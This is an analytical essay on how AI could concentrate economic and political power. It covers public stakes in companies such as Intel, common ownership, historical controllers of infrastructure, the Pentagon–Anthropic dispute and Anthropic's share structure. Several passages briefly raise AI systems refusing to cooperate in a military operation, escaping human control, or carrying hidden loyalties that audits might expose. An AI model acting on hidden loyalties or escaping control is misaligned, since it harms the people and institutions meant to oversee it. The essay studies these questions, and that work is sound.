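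Officials have had plenty of influence over Intel anyway. *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”* (龙, Long), a Chinese summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, goes to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials and that his finance chief briefs one of them every quarter. It also says that Trump and the commerce secretary asked Apple's chief executive to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, while Apple was seeking an exemption from a planned 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. Trump later announced that Apple would use chips made by Intel.

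This looks like the conflict of interest critics predicted, with the government using its power over one company to find customers for another it partly owns. But the talks with Apple happened around the same time as the Intel deal, so the government's stake may not have been the reason. The administration also wants more chips made in America for security reasons, and might have pressed Apple just as hard without owning any of Intel.

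Events at Nvidia suggest that officials can influence a company without owning shares in it. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's chair told investors that the board had no plans to bring back Jensen Huang, whom it had removed as chief executive less than two weeks earlier. By 23 November the directors had unanimously reinstated him. Kasanmascheff reports that Nvidia said senior US officials had assured the board that Huang posed no risk to national security, and that Trump said he had persuaded the directors. The government had no stake in Nvidia at the time. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* mentions the company only as a possible next addition.

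Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the Intel deal "straight-up coercion", in a comment repeated in The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. He fears that companies will start basing decisions on what the government demands instead of what is best for the business. An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued to undo the deal. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate, and won the immediate release of the grants. The Commerce Department says the law lets it set such terms. The court has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026.

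The stake has done well as an investment. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give…* (2026), a hostile opinion column, values it at $27.1 billion on 1 December, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. Even the lower figure is too high if it includes shares that Intel hasn't yet released. According to Kasanmascheff, Intel issued about 275 million shares at closing and had released about 24 million more by late September, as it did the defence work. At the December price, those 299 million shares would be worth about $18.7 billion.

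Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, offer the best defence of public stakes. They fault the administration for acquiring its shares with little or no public debate, and note that public bodies own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel without their countries having become like China. They credit such holdings with keeping jobs from moving abroad. Sanders's bill would partly address their concern, since Congress would debate it and the commissioners would have published aims.

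Volkswagen is a mixed example, though. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes, and its premier sits on the supervisory board. In 2015 Stephan Weil, then premier, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the company's emissions cheating. He said he was checking it for factual and legal errors, but few regulators would want to defend letting a company review a speech about its own misconduct.

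A government with a stake large enough to steer a company also has a strong reason to protect that company. Norway largely avoids this conflict by holding small stakes in many companies, but this gives it little power over any one of them. A government could try to keep both its influence and its impartiality by putting its shares in one agency and its regulators in another, but the same president might appoint the heads of both.

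### Who pays the toll and who collects it

Citizens who own part of a monopoly receive some of its profit, but whether they gain overall depends on how much of that profit came from them. In the earlier example, a controller collected $360 billion a year in tolls. If all of this were profit and the controller paid it all out to shareholders, a public fund with 5% of the shares would receive $18 billion a year. If citizens paid the whole toll, they would still be $342 billion a year worse off.

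More generally, if citizens own a share *s* of the company and pay a share *c* of the tolls *T*, their net gain is

(*s* − *c*) × *T*.

They come out ahead only when they own a larger share of the company than they pay of its tolls.

| Public stake | Share of tolls citizens pay | Citizens receive | Citizens pay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | $18 billion | $324 billion | −$306 billion |
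| 50% | 90% | $180 billion | $324 billion | −$144 billion |
| 50% | 30% | $180 billion | $108 billion | +$72 billion |
| 5% | 3% | $18 billion | $10.8 billion | +$7.2 billion |

Some individuals could gain from tolls even when citizens lose as a group. Suppose the public owns half the company, and the country's 340 million citizens pay all the tolls, which are set at 2%. Each citizen would receive about $529 a year in dividends. A pensioner who spends $15,000 a year through the infrastructure would pay $300 in tolls, leaving her $229 better off. If the government then proposed to cap the toll at 1%, she would save $150 in tolls but lose $265 in dividends. She would have a good reason to vote against the cap, although it would leave citizens as a whole $90 billion a year better off.

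The last two rows of the table describe a company that earns most of its money abroad, the case that worries the writer Evgeny Morozov. In a Financial Times essay that Internazionale published in Italian, he argues that Altman's and Sanders's plans would make every American a partner in an empire. Norway's wealth came from its own seabed, but he says an American AI fund would depend partly on profits that exist because Washington keeps advanced chips from China, a restriction that keeps AI expensive for everyone else. He also notes that Sanders attributes AI's value to the collective intelligence of humanity but would pay dividends only to Americans.

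Morozov's greater concern is political. Today a country can turn down a data centre fairly easily. A billion-dollar project in Kenya has stalled, for example, and Mexico's president has said her country must not become the world's data centre. Once Americans received regular payments from AI, Morozov argues, a government that refused would face opposition from millions of people with dividends to lose, as well as from officials in Washington.

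He partly relies on the claim that training uses most of AI's energy, so data centres could go wherever electricity is cheap. That claim is probably out of date, because Goldstein and Salib estimate that answering users' requests cost OpenAI about five times as much as training GPT-5. But companies can also put many of the data centres that answer requests abroad, so his conclusion may still hold. The profits are less certain than he implies, because foreigners who can run a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the best American one won't pay an unlimited premium for the American model. If the profits do come, though, he is right that a national dividend would do nothing for the people abroad whose payments produced them, and could turn American voters against rules that would help those people.

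One response to the toll problem is to own shares in both the controller and the businesses that pay its tolls. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company in the economy, and businesses bear half of the $360 billion in tolls. The fund gains $18 billion as part-owner of the controller and loses $9 billion as part-owner of its customers. It would still favour the toll, but only half as strongly. Owning part of every company gives the fund less reason to help one exploit another, but also less reason to want them to compete.

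### One owner for every rival

Suppose one AI developer can gain $2 billion in profit by cutting its price, while its rival loses $3 billion. An investor with 10% of the first company and none of the second would make $200 million from the price cut, but an investor with 10% of both would lose $100 million. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies, and some fear that it weakens competition even if nobody asks the companies to collude.

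The best-known evidence comes from Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), which covers American airline routes from 2001 to 2014. Antitrust authorities usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Azar and colleagues used a modified index that also counts overlapping owners:

Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼsₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ).

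Here sⱼ is airline j's share of the route, βᵢₖ is the fraction of airline k that investor i owns, and γᵢⱼ is the fraction of control that investor i has over airline j. If two airlines each carry half the passengers and have no owners in common, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. If the same investors own and control both equally, the index is 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

On the average airline route, overlapping ownership raised market concentration by more than ten times the amount that authorities would have presumed harmful in a merger. Azar and colleagues estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They found a similar pattern when they looked only at ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which had nothing to do with conditions on any particular route.

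Critics dispute that common owners caused the higher fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reworked the evidence and found that the link between common ownership and fares came from the market shares in the index, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. For example, an airline that is popular in one city may have both a large share and high fares there, whoever owns it. The results also depended on how much control shareholders are assumed to keep when an airline is bankrupt. Kennedy and colleagues (2017) modelled how airlines set prices and found no evidence that common ownership raised them. Azar and colleagues have defended their findings.

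It is also hard to see how a fund manager with 7% of an airline would affect the fare from Denver to Omaha. One suggestion is that common owners, who hold shares in competing companies, can weaken competition just by not pressing managers to compete. Antón and colleagues (2023) argue that such owners tie company managers' pay less closely to performance, so those managers have less reason to compete hard.

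The airline evidence is too contested to show that ordinary index funds raise prices. The concern is much stronger for Sanders's commission, because it would have half the votes at every large AI company. Its duty to promote competition would conflict with its responsibility for assets that would lose value in a price war. Several competing public funds, each with shares in only one developer, would avoid the problem, but each fund's returns would then depend on a single company.

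### Whether spreading power would make AI more dangerous

The objections so far assume that spreading power is desirable. In the article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers reasons it might not be. A sole AI developer would have no competitors, so it would be less tempted to skimp on safety, which might reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. Terrorists would find it harder to use AI to make a biological weapon if only one group had models that could help.

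These risks depend mainly on who can build and use the most capable AI, which share ownership doesn't determine. A company with 300 million shareholders can still restrict its best biology model to vetted laboratories. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without owning a share. Huang and Manning's basic allocation of computing power is an intermediate case, because the danger depends on which models people can run with it.

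Shares could still affect the race indirectly. People who live on AI dividends may oppose a pause that would reduce their income. But an owner with half the votes at every American developer could press them all to slow down together, even if each would refuse to do so alone for fear of falling behind. An antitrust official would deplore the weaker competition, but it could be useful in this case, though it wouldn't restrain developers in China.

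Hadshar rejects the choice between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe, because regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the risk of catastrophe without putting one group in charge. The struggle to become that group could also be dangerous, because contenders who expected the winner to take everything would gamble more. Some measures reduce both kinds of risk. For example, the audits she proposes for hidden loyalties could also expose unintended goals. She concludes that it is unclear whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other dangers overall.

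She would share the best AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Deciding what is safe is difficult because the developer usually knows the most about its model and also profits from keeping competitors away from it. Open-access rules raise the same problem. A cloud company with a duty to serve everyone must be able to refuse a customer who is designing a pathogen, but it could misuse that exception to refuse a rival. An outside body that reviewed refusals within days would make such misuse harder, if it had the expertise to judge them.

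Hadshar also warns that attempts to prevent concentrated power can backfire. Publicising how a small group could seize power might give someone the idea, or persuade rivals to seize it first. Closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. The Intel deal makes that risk less theoretical. She therefore favours measures that a power-seeker would struggle to exploit, such as audits and transparency. By that standard, a published price list for computing is safer than a commission with half the votes at every large AI company, because an official who captured the commission would also gain control of the companies.

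## Whether control of infrastructure has ever become control of a society

The East India Company started as a business and came to rule a society, but it needed an army to do so. Other controllers of infrastructure have stopped well short of governing, usually because a state could overrule them, though some states took decades to act. AI would make domination more likely if it removed whatever held those controllers back.

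### The company that governed

Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. In Bengal, a rich province of the Mughal Empire, the Company ran fortified trading posts. From 1717, the emperor exempted its goods from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees also used the Company's customs passes for their private trade, and so undersold Indian merchants who had to pay the duties.

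Bengal's ruler, the nawab, objected to the abuse of the passes and to the Company's new fortifications, and in 1756 he captured Calcutta. Robert Clive defeated him at Plassey the next year with about 3,000 soldiers, after Bengal's leading bankers and one of the nawab's own commanders had agreed to change sides. In 1763 a later nawab, Mir Qasim, abolished the duties for everyone, which put Indian merchants on the same terms as the Company's men. The Company went to war and drove him out. In 1765 the emperor, whose forces had fought beside Mir Qasim's and lost, granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year.

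The people who paid those taxes had no way to remove the Company. Parliament could, but it had financial reasons to wait. From 1767 the Company paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament began to regulate the Company's rule in India only in 1773, when the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million. Ten years later the House of Commons voted to put the Company under government commissioners. The Company campaigned against the bill, the king pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the ministry that had proposed it fell. A weaker act in 1784 set up a board to supervise the Company. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, 93 years after the Company had started collecting taxes.

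The East India Company's history is good evidence that a government can be slow to restrain a company that pays it, but weaker evidence that controlling infrastructure is enough to rule. When Mir Qasim ended the Company's customs advantage by decree, the Company needed soldiers to restore it. A payment company in the same position would have to accept the decree or persuade a government to fight for it.

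### Railways and the governments they lobbied

In many American towns, railways were the only way to get goods to market. A farmer on a line with no competitor could pay more to send grain 100 miles than a merchant paid to send it 500 miles between two cities served by several lines. In 1872 John D. Rockefeller and several railways planned to raise freight rates on oil and give his group a rebate, including part of what its rivals paid. Pennsylvania cancelled the scheme's charter within months, before it began operating. By then Rockefeller had bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, some of whom sold because they expected the scheme to ruin them.

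The Southern Pacific came closest to turning control of a railway into political control. It owned most of the track in California, gave free passes to politicians and judges, and ran a political department that helped choose candidates in both parties. When voters created a commission in 1879 to regulate it, the railway soon had most of the commissioners on its side. Historians disagree about how complete its power was. In the 1890s it failed to persuade Congress to build the port of Los Angeles beside its wharf at Santa Monica instead of at San Pedro. Its hold on the state broke after 1910, when Hiram Johnson won the governorship by promising to get it out of politics. California then strengthened the commission and let citizens propose laws and recall officials.

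The federal government was slow too. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but the Supreme Court ruled ten years later that the act didn't allow the new commission to set rates. By 1905 the commission had lost 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Court. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became attorney general in 1893, had advised one railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it satisfied the public while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Congress didn't give the commission the power to cap rates until 1906. Most farmers couldn't use lorries instead of railways until the 1920s or later, so they relied on political protection for some 40 years, and that protection was poor for about half of that time.

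These cases contradict the claim that economic control becomes permanent political control, but they also show that elections can take a generation to dislodge a controller. That would be too slow if AI allowed a company to entrench itself in five years.

### When a state controls the hub

A government can gain power from infrastructure that a company runs. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments can use this power against other countries. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because of network effects. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut an adversary off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". After 2001, for example, American officials obtained records of international payments from SWIFT, the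 banks' messaging system.

The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that jurisdiction. A country that only has many users on the network can use neither effect. Its best defence is to move the traffic to a hub it controls, as Russia did with card payments.

In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions. Russia set up a national card-processing company that year, and by April 2015 domestic payments on Visa and Mastercard cards went through it. The first cards of its own network, Mir, followed in December. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, going further than the sanctions required, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working in Russian shops. Banks let customers use them after their expiry dates.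 Mir's share of domestic card payments rose from about a quarter in 2021 to more than half within two years.

Russia had therefore replaced the domestic part of the system in about a year, seven years before it needed the replacement. The cut-off was much more effective abroad. Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working in other countries, including for people who had just left because they opposed the war. Several Turkish banks that had accepted Mir stopped in September 2022, after the US Treasury warned that helping Mir's operator expand could bring sanctions. The cut-off badly harmed travellers and emigrants but gave the card companies no say over how Russia was governed.

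Ukraine had no time to build a substitute for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its government asked for the service two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and the army came to rely on it for communications and for guiding drones. Later that year Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that engineers had also switched off coverage around Kherson on his orders during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

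If the report is right, Musk, a private citizen, could stop part of a foreign army's operation with one instruction. Ukraine couldn't overrule him. The American government could have tried, and in 2023 the Pentagon gained some control over the decision by signing its own contract for Starlink. Three years into the war, Starlink had around 50,000 terminals in Ukraine, while the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000. Musk's power was limited to refusing service, which could leave a unit without communications but didn't let him tax Ukrainians or appoint their ministers.

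### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI did not carry out its threat to stop supplying Cursor. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It planned to end access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and to provide no new models in the meantime. On that day it extended access instead, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced model Astra.

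Cursor had substitutes from the first day. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that users could have kept access to those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Truell still complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". No regulator or court was involved in deciding whether OpenAI had to be neutral.

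OpenAI has given only two reasons for changing its mind: technical progress and stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. If so, competition stopped OpenAI by making the cut-off expensive. A start-up that brought in less money, or relied on OpenAI for 95% of its traffic, might still have been cut off.

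### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had more power than Anthropic in their dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts that neither side contests. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

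On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

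The Pentagon had alternatives, but it couldn't switch to them immediately. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon banned contractors from using Claude but wanted Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months.

Two courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. On 27 August the California court held that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm.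 The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

The wider ban therefore remains blocked, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

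Anthropic tried to impose terms on its own government and lost the government's business. That counts against the idea that AI companies are already beyond the reach of the state, but it should worry people who fear the state. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government over unpaid bills would now also count as a supply chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

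### Governments that don't need their taxpayers

None of these disputes tests Hadshar's argument that governments would neglect their citizens if most public revenue came from AI companies. The closest evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue, the comparison Drago and Laine use in describing an "intelligence curse".

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for differences in income and several other factors, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford stronger security forces, and their economies may grow without the education and skilled work that help people to organise. His book *The Oil Curse* (2012) reported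 that oil-producing countries were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo think comparisons between countries confuse the effect of oil with other differences between them. Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while another has no oil and scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two would suggest that oil lowers a country's score by 6 points, while following the first country over time would suggest that oil has no effect.

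In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed up to 168 countries over time, with some records going back to 1800. They also compared oil and mineral producers with neighbours that had few resources, to estimate what might have happened without those resources. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources. In many of the tests, countries became slightly more democratic.

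Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that two centuries is too long to treat as a single period. Until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so few governments could live off it. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980, they found that oil had since made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This seems the best reading of the dispute, because the theory is about money that reaches the government. It also means the danger may depend on how governments tax an AI economy. A government that raised little from AI companies wouldn't be living off them, though it might struggle to fund itself.

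*The Political Resource Curse* (2013), a study of Brazilian towns by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, comes closer to showing cause and effect. Brazil's federal government gives towns more money once their population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets noticeably more than a similar town just below it. The study found that the extra money led to more corruption and to less educated candidates for mayor. The towns still held elections in which voters could remove their mayors.

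The evidence moderately supports the claim that rulers become less accountable when their revenue doesn't come from taxing citizens. It gives much less support to the claim that such revenue would destroy an established democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But oil doesn't replace workers across the whole economy, so no oil state has lost both its need for taxpayers and most of its need for workers. Oil states also usually own their oil, whereas a government that taxed private AI companies might have to keep them happy. The East India Company's payments of £400,000 a year to the British government are a better parallel for that problem, and they protected the Company only temporarily.

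### Which checks would survive automation

The cases differ most in how quickly the people affected could find a substitute and in who could overrule the controller.

| Case | Layer | Who was cut off or ruled | Substitute | Who could overrule the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Trading posts, then taxation | Bengal, later much of India | None | Parliament |
| American railways | Freight | Farmers and small shippers paid more | Lorries, after decades | State and federal governments |
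| Visa and Mastercard | Card payments | Customers of Russian banks | Ready at home, partial abroad | The US government |
| Starlink | Communications | Some Ukrainian units | Very little after three years | The US government, in part |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Models | Nobody, in the end | Immediate | Possibly a court, under the contract |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Government purchasing | Anthropic | Up to six months for the Pentagon | Courts, which disagree |

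Employees did little to stop the people who controlled infrastructure. In 1894 railway workers halted much of the traffic west of Chicago in support of strikers at the Pullman company, but federal troops broke the boycott. SpaceX's engineers, if Reuters is right, carried out the order to switch off coverage. During the Anthropic dispute, more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on military use of their company's models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), but they stayed at work.

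The exception is the rebellion of 1857, when most of the Company's Indian regiments in northern India mutinied or were disarmed. The rebellion ended the Company's rule, but Britain defeated the rebels with other troops and continued to rule India. On this evidence, clerks and engineers are a fairly weak check on power, and replacing them with AI would remove much less restraint than replacing soldiers.

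An AI system could refuse an order in a soldier's place, but the Washington court accepted the possibility of refusal as a reason to exclude Claude. The law would still formally bind a government that bought only models that never refused, but those models might carry out an illegal order before any judge heard of it, and no soldier would be there to object. Automation could therefore weaken the checks on governments more than it weakens governments' power over companies.

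The state's power over companies depends partly on how it receives their technology. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't access Claude once it was running in the Pentagon's systems, so Anthropic couldn't have switched it off during a war. But SpaceX runs its own satellites and can change their coverage at any moment. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model has months to deal with a hostile supplier, but it may have no time at all if it rents the model by the hour.

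Automation could make some suppliers easier to replace than others. Russia needed a year to reroute its card payments, and AI that writes software could make a similar change faster. It would help less if a country needed thousands of satellites or a chip factory, at least until robots could build those much faster too.

All these checks protect foreigners least. Californians could elect Hiram Johnson, but no one in Bengal could vote for Parliament, and Ukrainians have no vote in the country that regulates Starlink. Most countries will probably rent much of their AI from American or Chinese companies. Their citizens could lose access because of a decision in Washington or Beijing, even if no company ever dominates the people of its own country.

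## Whether shareholders control what they own

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means reported in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that shareholders no longer controlled many of America's largest companies. In 44% of the 200 largest companies outside banking, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder had enough votes to challenge the managers. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1% of its shares. Managers in such companies nominated the directors and sent out the voting forms, so in practice they appointed their own successors.

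Universal basic capital would deliberately create many small shareholders, who would have little reason to get involved in how their companies are run. Suppose a woman with $1,000 of shares in an AI company spends an evening reading about a disputed board election. If electing the better candidates would raise the company's value by 5%, she would gain $50 if they won, but her vote would affect the result only if it decided the election.

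Berle and Means described one country at one time. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), Rafael La Porta and colleagues looked at the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies and found that 64% had a shareholder with at least a fifth of the votes. Families controlled 30% of the companies and governments 18%. So when shareholders control a large company, it is usually because one of them holds a large share of the votes.

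### How much a large block decides

*Oceanic Games* (1961), by the mathematicians John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley, measures the power of one big shareholder in an "ocean" of small ones. Suppose an investor has 20% of the votes and countless small holders have the rest. One way to read the model is that every level of support among the small holders, from none of them to all of them, is equally likely. The investor decides the result whenever between 37.5% and 62.5% of the small holders' votes are in favour, since the proposal then passes with the investor's support and fails without it. That is a quarter of the possibilities, so the investor is decisive 25% of the time. For any block *w* smaller than one half, the probability is

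*w* / (1 − *w*).

Low turnout among small holders gives the block more power. If they vote only a fraction *t* of their shares, the probability that the block is decisive becomes *w* / (*t*(1 − *w*)), up to a maximum of 1. The investor with 20% is decisive half the time if half the small holders' shares are voted, and has outright control if less than a quarter are. Individual investors in American companies usually vote about 30% of their shares.

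| Size of the block | All small holders' shares vote | Half vote | 30% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 37% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| 30% | 43% | 86% | Certain |

These probabilities depend heavily on how the small holders vote. If each of them tossed a coin, their votes would almost cancel out and even a 1% block would nearly always decide the outcome. If two-thirds of them always opposed the investor, the 20% block would lose every time at full turnout. The model also assumes there is no second large block. If a founder holds 51% of the votes, the investor with 20% never decides the outcome.

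### How to get the votes without the shares

A founder can hold 51% of the votes with far less than half the shares by creating two classes of stock. If her shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, she needs only about 9.1% of the shares to outvote all the other shareholders. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026). Investors haven't obviously suffered. Ritter found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. But founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping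 control, so the extra votes may not have caused the better returns.

A pyramid of companies has the same effect with ordinary shares. Suppose a family owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of B, which owns just over half of C. The family chooses A's directors, who use A's shares to choose B's directors, who use B's shares to choose C's. The family therefore controls C with a claim on only about 12.5% of its profits (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a public fund owned the rest of C directly, it would receive nearly four times as much of C's profit as the family, but the family could outvote it every time. Berle and Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railways with more than $2 billion of assets after investing less than $20 million.

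Both devices also weaken the threat of a takeover. Shareholders who can't outvote bad managers can normally sell, and if the price falls far enough, an outsider may buy a majority and replace the board. That can't happen if the person with most of the votes refuses to sell.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. The public offering raised about $81 billion before the banks exercised an option on extra shares, as Zinner (2026) recounts from the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The company has five classes of shares:

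| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
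| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | None | On a few specified matters |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the other three directors. If every public investor opposed the founders' candidate, that candidate would still win. The prospectus warns that Class A holders generally can't affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

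The founders' share of the profits is far smaller than their share of the votes. Financial Express lists about 242 million Class A shares for each of them, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. After they give away 80% of their shares, as they have promised, they will have a claim on about 2% of the profits but still control the general vote. New share sales can't dilute the Class F share.

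Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can direct that share. If no four agree, the share follows the Class A vote, so public investors could then decide the result. This would be rare on a yes-or-no question, because seven people can't tie unless one abstains or leaves. The founders' majority ends when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, so shareholders would need several annual meetings to replace them all. The trust would still elect the majority of directors.

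The trust is supposed to keep the company to its public purpose. It can't dismiss the chief executive, but the board can, and the trust elects most of the directors. Its trustees appoint their own successors. The current four are a global health executive, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this group looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

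Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such override in the company's charter and noted that the trust's own agreement wasn't public. The override is a sensible safeguard against trustees who go badly wrong, since nobody outside the trust appoints them. But stockholders may also be able to use it when the trust is most needed. If the trustees' directors stopped the sale of a profitable model because it was dangerous, the employees' shares could quickly lose value. The founders would have less to lose once they had given away most of their shares, though they might still think the trustees were wrong.

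The public benefit fund holds about 5% of the company but has no general vote, because its 846.8 million shares are Class N. The shares generally become Class A when they pass to an unaffiliated owner, so a charity that received some could vote them, but those votes would count within the 49.9%. Three days after Anthropic announced it, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not said who would oversee the fund.

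Some of the largest investors have no general vote either. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, in Class N shares. They have other leverage, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its contracts with suppliers set out when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a supplier that can withhold computing may have more influence than a million small shareholders who can only vote and will be outvoted.

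Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that investors might push it to take risks with the public's safety. In its filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits with its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Protection from takeovers also matters more if the buyer might be an authoritarian government or someone acting for one.

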